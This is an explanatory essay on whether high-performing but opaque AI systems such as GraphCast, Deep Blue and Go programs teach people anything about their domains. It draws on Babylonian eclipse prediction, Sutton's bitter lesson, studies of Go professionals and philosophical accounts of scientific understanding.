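# Whether opaque AI systems that perform well teach us anything about the domains they master

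## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

An AI system can be very good at a task even when nobody, including its builders, can explain how it arrives at its results. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, often forecasts more accurately than programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere, although it contains no explicit statement of those equations. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of folded proteins. Chess engines beat grandmasters with moves that the grandmasters cannot always explain. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what people learn from such successes about the *target domain*, the part of the world or of mathematics that a system's task is about (the weather, proteins, chess), rather than the system itself.

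The same question arises for much older methods of prediction. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast to ancient devices and calendars that forecast eclipses very precisely but contained nothing about gravity or orbits. Eclipses are a good test case because people now know both the old method and why it worked.

### Forecasting eclipses without their cause

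The recipe is based on the Saros, a cycle of 223 lunar months, each counted from new moon to new moon. A Saros lasts about 6,585.3 days, or 18 years, 11 days and 8 hours. One Saros after an eclipse, a very similar one usually occurs.

Brack-Bernsen and Steele, in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*, reconstruct how Babylonian astronomers used the Saros to predict eclipses. The months in which a lunar eclipse can happen are usually six months apart, and occasionally five. If one Saros of 223 months holds *a* gaps of six months and *b* gaps of five, then 6*a* + 5*b* = 223, and the solution with the fewest short gaps is *a* = 33 and *b* = 5. So each Saros has 38 eclipse possibilities. The astronomers spread the short gaps as evenly as they could, which gave groups of eight, seven, eight, seven and eight possibilities. They then lined this pattern up with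 eclipses they had seen, and could read off every later possibility. They were doing this by about 575 BC at the latest.

To predict an eclipse's hour as well as its month, they took the time an earlier eclipse began and added the part of the Saros beyond whole days. This remainder varies between about six and nine hours. One surviving tablet models the variation with a list of numbers that, over 18 years, rise in equal steps and then fall.

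*Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compares the surviving forecasts with modern computations. More than half of the 40 lunar predictions match eclipses in which the Moon entered the Earth's full shadow, and most of the others match fainter eclipses. The predicted times are typically off by a little over an hour. All 61 solar predictions match an eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon, and their times are typically off by just under two hours. The records show no improvement in accuracy over the last seven centuries BC.

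Mesopotamian sources seldom directly address what causes an eclipse, according to *Late Babylonian reflections on the planets as the cause of eclipses* (Ossendrijver, 2025), which examines two late texts that do. The Babylonians may still have had theories. Historians disagree about whether their astronomy was theoretical or only fitted numbers to data, as *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* (Steele, 2025) reports, though the specialists all count it as science. But the Saros recipe alone doesn't include a cause, so a person can apply it perfectly while believing anything about what darkens the Sun.

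The cause is a matter of shadows. The Moon darkens the Sun when it passes between the Sun and the Earth, and the Earth darkens the Moon when it stands between the Moon and the Sun. This does not happen every month, because the Moon's orbit is tilted by about five degrees, and at most new and full moons the three bodies miss the line. They line up only when the Moon is near a *node*, one of the two points where its path crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Saros works because of a near-coincidence between three different lunar months, for which Espenak, in *Eclipses and the Saros*, gives the figures:

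- 223 months from new moon to new moon last 6,585.32 days.
- 242 months from node to node last 6,585.36 days.
- 239 months from the Moon's nearest approach to the next last 6,585.54 days.

So after one Saros the Moon is again new (or full), near the same node and at almost the same distance from the Earth. The geometry also explains the recipe's failures. In the extra third of a day the Earth turns another 120 degrees, so the next solar eclipse in the series falls about a third of the way round the globe to the west, as in the sequence of 1999, 2017 and 2035. The match between the months is also imperfect, so the alignment slips by about half a degree each cycle and the series ends after some 1,226 to 1,550 years, which a user could not learn from the table of 38 possibilities.

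Babylonian astronomers probably did not know that local time depends on longitude, according to *The Saros cycle and Edmond Halley*, a page from the physics department of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. They could say when an eclipse was possible, but some of the eclipses they predicted took place below their horizon or in distant countries. The English astronomer Edmond Halley published a map of the shadow's predicted path for the solar eclipse of 1715. *Cosmic Meteorology* (2021) puts the error at about four minutes in time and 30 kilometres on the ground. Halley's better clocks and maps also helped, but he could not have worked out the path without the geometry.

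*Prediction* means stating correctly what an observation will show. *Explanation* means stating why it will show that, and a good explanation also covers cases nobody has observed. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes up the physicist David Deutsch's point that summaries of past observations allow predictions about similar observations, while explanations have "reach" and apply even to novel or hypothetical situations, such as the Sun suddenly disappearing. If the Moon's orbit had no tilt, for example, there would be a solar eclipse at every new moon. Anyone who knows the geometry can work this out, but nobody could get it from the Saros table, even with another thousand years of eclipse records. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) draws the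 same distinction, between questions about what one will see and questions about what would happen if something were changed. It borrows from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin the contrast between Babylonian astronomers, who excelled at black-box prediction, and Greek astronomers, who built models.

### How training produces a network nobody can read

GraphCast and AlphaFold are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed, usually curved, function. The output goes to the neurons of the next layer.

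*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how such a network gets its weights in the common case where each training example comes with the right answer. Researchers choose the number and arrangement of the neurons and give the weights starting values. They run the examples through the network and use a formula called the *loss* to measure how far its outputs are from the right answers. An algorithm then changes the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the loss, and the process is repeated many times. The researchers then test the network on examples they kept out of the training. If it does well, they accept it. If not, they change the set-up and train again.

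A network with one weight, *w*, can illustrate a single training step. The network multiplies its input by *w*. Its only training example is the input 2 with the right answer 6. With *w* = 1, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the squared loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means raising *w* will lower the loss. If the algorithm raises *w* by a tenth of the slope's size, *w* becomes 2.6, the output 5.2 and the loss 0.64. The next step takes *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

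Anyone can read this finished network and see that it triples its input. This becomes impossible as the number of weights grows. Machine learning models typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions (Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*). No weight is labelled as a temperature or a pressure, and what each one contributes depends on thousands of others and on the current input. An engineer can print out every weight, redo every multiplication by hand and get the same forecast without knowing which pattern in the data the forecast relied on.

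A conventional weather simulation starts with equations that people already have reason to believe, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, and the computer works out their consequences step by step. No human can follow all those steps either, but each variable stands for a physical quantity, so a meteorologist who wonders what moisture contributes to a storm can find the terms for moisture and change them. In the trained network, people chose the data, the layout and the loss, and the algorithm set everything else. Physics-informed neural networks combine the two approaches by including known equations in the loss, so that training penalises outputs that violate them. Shalyt and colleagues note that these networks still need somebody to supply the theory and do not discover it.

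### Opacity, and the difference between understanding a system and understanding with it

The usual word for the engineer's predicament is *opacity*, and the usual definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. Under his 2009 definition, which Buijsman and Durán quote, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know some of its relevant elements at that time. The relevant elements are the steps from input to output that bear on whether to trust the result or how to explain it, not details such as the temperature of the chip. Because opacity is relative to a person and a time, research can reduce it.

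Humphreys also defined a stricter kind, *essential* opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, traces how Humphreys extended the idea to neural networks, on the grounds that the computer, not the programmer, constructs the internal representations. Whether networks are essentially opaque or only opaque for now is partly an empirical question that depends on progress in *interpretability*, which means both the degree to which people can describe what a trained system computes and the research that tries to raise it. Stein and Raidl add that the training process can be opaque as well as the finished network. Designers with full access to every change in the weights may still not understand how the network learned, so secrecy is not the main cause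 of the opacity.

Interpretability research aims mainly to understand the system itself, which is different from using the system to understand its target domain. In the philosophical literature that Buijsman and Durán survey, explanations of why a model gave a certain output are called *process explanations*, and explanations of why the thing it predicts occurs are called *phenomenon explanations*.

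A person can understand how a device works without learning why the events it predicts happen, and can learn facts from a device without understanding how it works. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device, forecast eclipses from the 223-month cycle. *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (Freeth 2014) describes how the user wound the gears forward to a chosen month and read the symbol under a pointer, which showed whether an eclipse was possible, of which type and at what hour. A clockmaker with a full drawing of the gears that drive this pointer would understand them completely but would not learn from them that eclipses are shadows. Users of the Babylonian recipe also knew every step of their method. A doctor, by contrast, can learn from a scanner that a patient's wrist is broken while knowing nothing about how the software assembles the image.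 A trained network might also give *explanatory understanding*, which means grasping why something is the case by having a correct explanation and being able to reason with it. Whether it can is harder to settle, because the explanation needs a source.

### Four kinds of lesson

"What does it teach us?" combines several questions with different answers. A system might supply answers to particular questions, facts about what is possible or predictable, explanations of why things happen, or methods for solving similar problems. It can supply some of these without the others, which we can see by comparing the Saros recipe with a hypothetical neural network that is trained on the same clay tablets and forecasts eclipses equally well.

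Both give *answers*: the month of the next possible eclipse and roughly the hour. A correct eclipse date is a fact about the Sun and Moon that nobody knew before the forecast, so it counts as knowledge, though people sometimes talk as if it hardly does.

Both methods also show something about *possibility and predictability*. The success of either one shows that eclipses neither come at random nor depend on things that no Babylonian could observe, and that records of past eclipses are enough to forecast later ones to within an hour or two. For the network, a good score on eclipses left out of the training would establish this without anyone looking inside it, even if no one had ever noticed the number 223.

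Neither gives an *explanation*. The recipe shows that 223 months matter but not why, and neither contains the answer to the question about an untilted orbit.

The Saros recipe and the imagined network differ in the *methods* they teach. The recipe is short, and anyone who learns it learns to search long records for an interval after which events repeat, then count forward. That method carries over to new problems. Brack-Bernsen and Steele think it most likely that Babylonian astronomers worked out their scheme on eclipses of the Moon and then applied it by analogy to eclipses of the Sun. Greek craftsmen later built the cycle into a bronze device. The imagined network might rely on the same interval or on something quite different, and its owner could not tell which by looking at the weights. The owner would know how to train another network, which is a method of a kind, but would have no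 new way of thinking about eclipses.

So the claim that the network teaches us nothing about eclipses is false if it is about answers or predictability, and true if it is about explanations. Two people could disagree about the claim and still agree on every fact of the case. Similarly, a chess engine shows its users that a strange-looking sacrifice wins, but they may still not know why it wins or how to find another.

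Only some of the dispute over AI in science is merely verbal in this way. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, fears a science that predicts very accurately using theories no human can comprehend. Some philosophers hold that networks find only correlations and so cannot explain phenomena. Others, including Emily Sullivan, think opacity need not prevent explanation. Sullivan thinks the obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting what a model relies on to what operates in the target domain. Humphreys thought that computational science pushes humans away from the centre of inquiry, and Ratti replies that scientists keep more control than that. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, values predictive systems highly but does not think science is only prediction. Shalyt and colleagues want AI that proposes explicit theories, but they take seriously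 the possibility that insisting on human understanding would only slow discovery.

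## The argument that computing power replaces explanation

In May 1997 an IBM computer called Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Later that month the chess writer Raymond Keene (1997), in *Playing the blues*, asked whether the machine had added anything new to people's understanding of chess. One argument for answering no, which applies just as well to later AI systems, has three premises:

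1. The system succeeds because of computing power and general methods, such as search and learning, that would work in many other domains.
2. What the computing power produces, such as billions of examined positions or millions of weights, is not in a form that people can take up.
3. An explanation has to be in a form that people can take up.

If all three are true, the success itself explains nothing about the domain. People who argue this way do not always have the same domain in mind, though. Keene was asking about chess, while the computer scientist John McCarthy, who published a version of the argument two weeks after Keene's column, was asking about thinking.

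### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

McCarthy's version appeared in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in Science. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists use this fruit fly to study heredity because a thousand of them fit in a bottle and a new generation takes two weeks. McCarthy thought chess programmers had lost sight of the equivalent aim, understanding intelligence. He compared them to geneticists who had spent their time since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila" and had ended up with a little science and some very fast flies. He had already complained in a draft, *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. The chess machine Deep Thought had recently beaten its first grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation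 as its opponent.

The review describes three methods that human players use and that McCarthy expected programs to need for problems harder than chess. One is *forward pruning*, which means dropping unpromising moves without examining them. Early chess programs did this too, but they sometimes dropped good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that their programs played better if they looked at everything. (McCarthy later heard that Deep Blue did some forward pruning deep in its search, and added a footnote to say so.)

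Another method is analogy. An early Soviet program could skip a move similar to one that had already failed in a parallel position, unless something had changed in the move's favour. Programmers abandoned this method too, so their programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times.

The remaining method is splitting the board into parts. People look at the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately and then consider how they interact, whereas chess programs handled only the whole position. To show how this limits them, McCarthy imagined "wide chess" on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play it almost as well as the normal game, and programs to be unable to search it deeply. If the wide board offers roughly four times as many moves in every position, a program looking eight moves ahead has 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as many lines to examine. A player who can treat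 the board as four ordinary boards has about four times as much to do, plus the work of checking how the parts affect each other.

McCarthy wanted tournaments to severely limit programs' computation, for example to one second per move on a single design of computer, so that programmers would have to compete on ideas. He was confident that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computation than Deep Blue used.

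McCarthy's complaint was mainly about what computer chess had taught people about intelligence. He took the amount of computing that Deep Blue needed as a measure of how little researchers understood the principles of AI. He did not claim that chess programs had nothing to teach about chess, and he thought that chess, studied in another way, had already taught something about thinking. One of his examples was the computer scientist Barbara Liskov's work on chess books. For certain endgames, the books teach something like a test for whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than a procedure for winning. There was also disagreement about the value of the matches. DeCoste (1998) argued that, despite some shortcomings, they had done AI research significant good.

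### What Deep Blue's search computes

A chess program of Deep Blue's kind goes through its own possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own next moves, and so on to some depth. It gives each final position a score and then works backwards. Where it is the program's turn, it picks the move with the highest score, and where it is the opponent's turn, it assumes the move with the lowest. Programmers call this *minimax*. McCarthy put the number of moves in a position at about 40, so each further *ply* (a move by one player) multiplies the number of lines by 40. At eight plies, or four moves each, there are

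40⁸ = 6,553,600,000,000

lines, about 6.6 trillion. Even at 200 million positions a second, that is about nine hours' work for one move.

*Alpha-beta pruning* gives the same answer for much less work. Suppose the program has established that move A leads to an even game at worst. It turns to move B and finds that the first reply it looks at costs it a rook. B is now worse than A whatever the other 39 replies lead to, so the program can ignore them. Forward pruning is a guess that a move is bad, but here the program skips only what cannot affect its choice. The saving is greatest when the program looks at the best moves first. The number of lines at eight plies then falls to

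40⁴ + 40⁴ − 1 = 5,119,999

or about 5 million, which Deep Blue could have examined in a fortieth of a second.

Grandmasters play well while examining far fewer positions than chess computers do. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, and Toshinori Munakata estimate that a grandmaster almost certainly never considers more than 1,000 branches before a move, except when following known openings. They estimate that Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, the average time for a move.

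The figure of 5 million is also a minimum, because a method that relies only on the scores of the final positions must check that many of them to be certain of the result. So a complete explanation of why a move is best at this depth, if it consists only of the search, has at least about 5 million lines.

Each of those lines is easy to read. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott 1997) notes that a log of the machine's computations makes perfect sense to chess masters. IBM's team refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match because that would have been like letting him listen in on its strategy meetings. So the second premise is not quite right about Deep Blue. People can take in what it produces a few lines at a time, but not all of it, and someone still has to work out which lines matter.

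### Sutton's bitter lesson and the chess knowledge in Deep Blue

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) treats what McCarthy regretted as the main lesson of seventy years of AI research. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed. They build their own knowledge of a domain into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later the improvement stalls, and the breakthrough comes from somebody using general methods that can make use of more and more computation. In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

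His first example is chess, where he describes the dismay of researchers who had tried to use the game's special structure and lost to programs that relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges and generalised cylinders, but have since replaced those methods with neural networks that contain only a few general assumptions about images.

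If Sutton is right, the first premise of the argument is true of most of the famous successes. Deep Blue is a less clear case than he suggests. Michael Nielsen, a self-described interested outsider to the field, points out in notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge of chess. One feature concerned rooks, which are normally worth more on a column with no pawns in their way. If the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the column, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus for an open column. The machine's designers thought this detail was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

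Simon and Munakata argue that knowledge of this kind explains most of Deep Blue's improvement between its loss to Kasparov in 1996 and its victory a year later. The machine's speed had only doubled. After pruning, each further ply multiplied the work by perhaps four or five, so doubling the speed added half a ply at most. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. In the other half of the same commentary, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited the victory to brute calculation. The two views are compatible, since Seirawan was explaining why Deep Blue was strong at all, while Simon and Munakata were explaining why it got stronger. IBM said little about the machine's chess knowledge, so Simon and Munakata had to infer its role from the games and from remarks by people close to the project. Even so,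 their arithmetic makes it hard to attribute the change to speed.

Sutton's account fits later systems better. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, and trained by playing against itself. Gobet and Sala (2019) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* that AlphaGo Zero, a related Go program that also trained from scratch, beat an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had already beaten the best human players. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if tried in 1997. He also complains that "ultimately", in Sutton's claim that general methods win in the end, could mean five years or a hundred.

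The origin of a system's skill matters less to the argument than it seems to. Programmers gave Deep Blue knowledge that people already had, but a system that starts from the rules alone may have learned something nobody knew. So the better the first premise fits a system, the more people could learn from it, provided they can work out what it has learned.

### What professional Go players took up

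Go provides the best evidence on this point. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Professionals have kept records of their games for centuries, and superhuman play can be dated to March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A year later the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

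Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had a strong Go program choose a move in the same position. They used the program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, and called the difference the Human-AI Gap. On average, the player's estimated chance of winning was about 3.5 percentage points lower after the human move than after the program's move.

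AlphaGo's victory barely changed the gap. For the next year and a half, professionals could study the moves AlphaGo had played but could not use the program to analyse other positions. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero came out, and others followed. Players could now set up any position and see how the program would continue and how each alternative changed the chance of winning. The gap then fell markedly in the first 50 moves of the game, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140. Professionals who were doing military service at the time and had no access to the programs did not improve.

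Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned once they could observe the AI's reasoning instead of only its actions. "Reasoning" is a generous term for the variations and probabilities that the new programs displayed, and the programs' weights were as unreadable as AlphaGo's. Comparing players with and without access to the programs also cannot separate the effect of seeing variations from the effect of having an opponent they could question without limit. But the comparison does make it unlikely that the improvement was only part of an existing trend.

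In a later, larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to simulate 10,000 continuations per move, 58 billion in total. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it loses compared with the program's choice. If the program's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's choice 52%, the score is 97. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

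The study also identified the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the records. This point had tended to come later over the years, as the stock of recorded games grew, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. Original moves also improved. Before superhuman AI, they scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, with the player and the stage of the game held constant. Afterwards familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and original ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09.

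Players could have got these results by memorising what the programs played, and in that case they would have learned only answers. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched the program's own choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence with no precedent, so players can't be reciting, and yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
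- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, dated just before 2016, so that a copied AI move would no longer count as original. The rise in originality hardly changed.

Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the improvement, although the researchers leave open how much players memorised. They also do not claim to have shown that AI caused the originality, or that the originality caused the better play. Because a Go program rates the play, people who train with similar programs may score well partly by picking up their style of play. This is less of a concern than in most fields, since these programs beat every human player.

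Later studies found less dramatic effects. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly around 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas young Japanese professionals had suddenly produced many in the early 1930s. This conflicts with the earlier studies less than it may seem to, because a slower rate of change does not mean that players went back to their old openings, and the first two moves leave out most of the part of the game in which players improved. Still, the result suggests that superhuman AI refined human opening play more than it overturned it.

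*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared 11.6 million chess moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of a top chess engine. The moves came from the games of the 20 best players, the 20 best juniors and the 20 best seniors in each year. Play mostly improved steadily. Juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived, but the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. One possible reason is that conventional engines had already overtaken the best humans by the mid-2000s, so chess players had been learning from superhuman programs for a decade, while superhuman Go programs arrived almost overnight. Another is that the study left out the first ten moves of each game because they are well-known theory, and Go players gained most in the early moves. The world's top player, Magnus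 Carlsen, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in terms of style.

The Go results show that the second premise is false as a general claim. Professionals learned something from opaque programs and used it in positions that neither they nor the programs had seen before. Of the four kinds of lesson, they learned methods as well as answers. It is harder to tell whether they also learned explanations, because a game record shows which move a player chose but not whether the player could say why it was good. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes one attempt to extract from AlphaZero the concepts that human players lack.

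### Domains that may have no short explanation

The second, less often quoted lesson of Sutton's essay is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, symmetries or multiple agents, which he says belong to an endlessly complex outside world. In his view, researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

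Sutton means this as advice on what to build, but it also suggests a reply to the argument that opaque systems explain nothing. If a domain is irredeemably complex, there may be no short explanation for anyone to find. The lack of one would then not be a shortcoming of the system, and the network would be about as good an account of the domain as anybody could get.

The reply may be true of some domains, but the success of a large network is poor evidence that it is true of a particular one. A network trained on Babylonian eclipse records could easily have thousands of weights, even though the explanation of eclipses fits in a paragraph. A successful network sets an upper limit on the complexity of the task, because it shows that a description no longer than the network is enough to make the predictions. The shortest description could be much shorter. There is no general way to find out how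 much shorter, because mathematicians have proved that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

"Short explanation" can also mean either short laws or short reasons for particular facts, and a domain can have the first without always having the second. The rules of chess fit on a page and fully determine whether a given move wins. But the reason a move wins in a particular position may be very long, like the 5 million lines of an eight-ply search. Sometimes a concept shortens it. A player who sees that a piece is trapped no longer needs to check thousands of lines, and Liskov's endgame tests shorten the reasons for a whole class of positions. In other positions, the only option may be to go through the cases.

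The Go results may show where one such boundary lies. Korean professionals improved in the first 50 moves but not in the next 90, even though the gap between them and the program was largest in the middle of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim speculate that the middle game may be too complex, and vary too much from one game to the next, for players to discover or learn new principles. The results fit the view that the opening has lessons short enough to learn and the middle game mostly does not. But the data end less than two and a half years after the free programs appeared, and players may have studied openings first because they come up in every game.

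Physics gives a reason to doubt Sutton's list. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems such as lattice field theory, which calculates the behaviour of quantum fields on a grid of points. Cranmer reports that conventional deep learning is close to hopeless on these problems but works once researchers build in the symmetries. A symmetry is a short statement, for example that the result of an experiment doesn't depend on which way the apparatus faces. Without the symmetries, a network seems to need far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees and says protein folding and computer graphics also progressed by combining machine learning with domain knowledge. He thinks the bitter lesson applies mostly where that knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

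Sutton could answer that with enough computation a network would find the symmetries without help, and for some problems he may be right. But the symmetries could still be stated briefly, so a general method's success in finding them would not be evidence that the domain has only complicated laws. On Rezende's view, the "no short explanation" reply is strongest for tasks like recognising a face or an accent, where people have never been able to write down what they know, and weakest in physics, where short explanations have often turned up.

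### Putting a confusion in a box

A related argument comes from *agent foundations*, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised models of intelligent agents to become less confused about them. Some of its researchers, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hold that the way to resolve a confusion about intelligence is to find the algorithm that would give rise to it. On this view, training a network to do the confusing thing may produce a system that works very well, but it leaves the researcher as confused as before.

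Their example is uncertainty about mathematics. A mathematician may be 90% sure of a conjecture that nobody has proved. Under the ordinary rules of probability, any statement that follows from the axioms should have a probability of 1, so those rules give a reasoner with limited time no method for arriving at 90%. If a network learned to predict very accurately which conjectures are true, its owners would have excellent probabilities but still couldn't explain how anyone ought to assign them.

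Deep Blue meets this standard better than McCarthy's review suggests. Minimax is one of the field's own examples of a good answer, because it idealises how people think when they reason "if I go there, she goes there", and someone could have derived it by watching themselves play. People know why a deeper search tends to give better moves, but they lack a short reason for each particular move. With a trained network, they usually lack both kinds of explanation.

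One objection is that calling these systems black boxes exaggerates the mystery. A network is hard to understand largely because it contains so much information, just as a tax code can be too long to grasp as a whole even if every clause is readable. One can write out any of the network's outputs as a very long sum of weighted terms. People reject this as an explanation because they want one that uses ordinary words, contains no arbitrary-looking numbers and fits in their heads, but such an explanation may not exist. Philosophers have tried for centuries to define everyday concepts without much success, and if the concept of a chair has no tidy definition, we can't expect to find one inside a network that recognises chairs.

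McDermott makes a similar point in reply to the many commentators who said in 1997 that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argues that any real explanation of intelligence will describe it in terms of steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely in comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster would notice only that the right comparison came to mind, but if a program did the same thing, everyone would see the laborious checking and call it blind. So people must be able to follow an explanation, as the third premise requires, but it need not resemble an expert's experience of insight.

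Agent foundations researchers could accept all of this, since an algorithm made of blind steps is what they are looking for. Their argument is convincing when the question is how something should work in principle, because no number of good predictions can answer that. It is less convincing as a reason to think that the predictions teach us nothing. If a network could distinguish true conjectures from false ones without proving them, its success would show that they differ in ways that are much easier to detect than a proof is to find. That would be a discovery about mathematics, and the network's owners could make it without examining how the network works.

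## What it takes to understand a phenomenon through a model

Suppose a meteorologist trains a neural network on decades of weather records, and it correctly forecasts a thunderstorm for tomorrow afternoon. The meteorologist now knows that a storm is coming, but whether they also understand why depends on what understanding involves. Philosophers of science largely neglected that question until about twenty years ago. One view, which Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces back at least to Aristotle, is that people who know that an eclipse occurred come to understand why when they learn its cause. Two influential recent accounts also require them to be able to reason with the explanation.

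### Two accounts of understanding

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the observations, does not contradict itself and rests on an *intelligible* theory. In his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". The kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, passes this test for anyone who knows a little physics. They can see that heating a gas in a sealed can makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises, without calculating by how much.

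Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the people using it. Physicists have made theories usable by picturing them, tracing causes or thinking of mechanisms, and de Regt draws on nearly three centuries of physics to argue that none of these methods worked every time. A theory can therefore be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that a theory's intelligibility can change over time.

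The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more detailed list, which Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), sets out. In Hills's view, a person understands why something is the case if they correctly believe that a certain fact explains it and have six abilities. Someone who understands why a solar eclipse happens, for example, can:

- follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
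- give it in their own words;
- conclude from the Moon's position that the Sun will go dark;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for example that a Moon too far away to cover the whole Sun will leave a bright ring;
- work back from the darkened Sun to the Moon's position;
- work back in a similar case, for example from a bright ring to a more distant Moon.

A pupil who has only memorised that a solar eclipse happens when the Moon blocks the Sun can repeat that explanation, but would not be able to explain why some eclipses leave a bright ring around the Moon.

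Both accounts are about explanatory understanding. *Objectual understanding* means grasping how the parts of a subject are connected, which may fall short of knowing why anything happens. A farmer may know that falling pressure, damp air and a certain kind of cloud tend to come before a storm, and may use each as evidence of the others, without knowing what causes storms. For the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, one thing may be connected to another by making it more probable, being evidence for it, logically implying it or explaining it. Someone who grasps the explanatory connections also has explanatory understanding, but a person can grasp many of the other connections without grasping any explanatory ones.

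### Five conditions and a simple setting

Beisbart, a philosopher at the University of Bern, wanted to reconcile scepticism about neural networks with more hopeful views, such as the one in Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. To avoid a verdict that depends on one philosopher's definition, Beisbart puts together five broad conditions for explanatory understanding, modelled on the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief:

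1. The person has an explanation. This is an argument that leads to a statement of what happened. It must also contain a law of nature, describe a cause or mechanism, or follow a pattern of reasoning that unifies many different phenomena, and it must leave out irrelevant information.
2. The explanation is correct, meaning that it is true or at least fits the observations in the respects that matter. It may simplify a great deal.
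3. The person accepts the explanation.
4. The person can draw conclusions from it, including conclusions about what would have happened if things had been different.
5. The person has good reasons for accepting it.

The rule against irrelevant information excludes arguments such as "All table salt under a magic spell dissolves in water; this salt is under a spell; therefore, it will dissolve." Both premises could be true if someone recited a spell over the salt, but the spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves.

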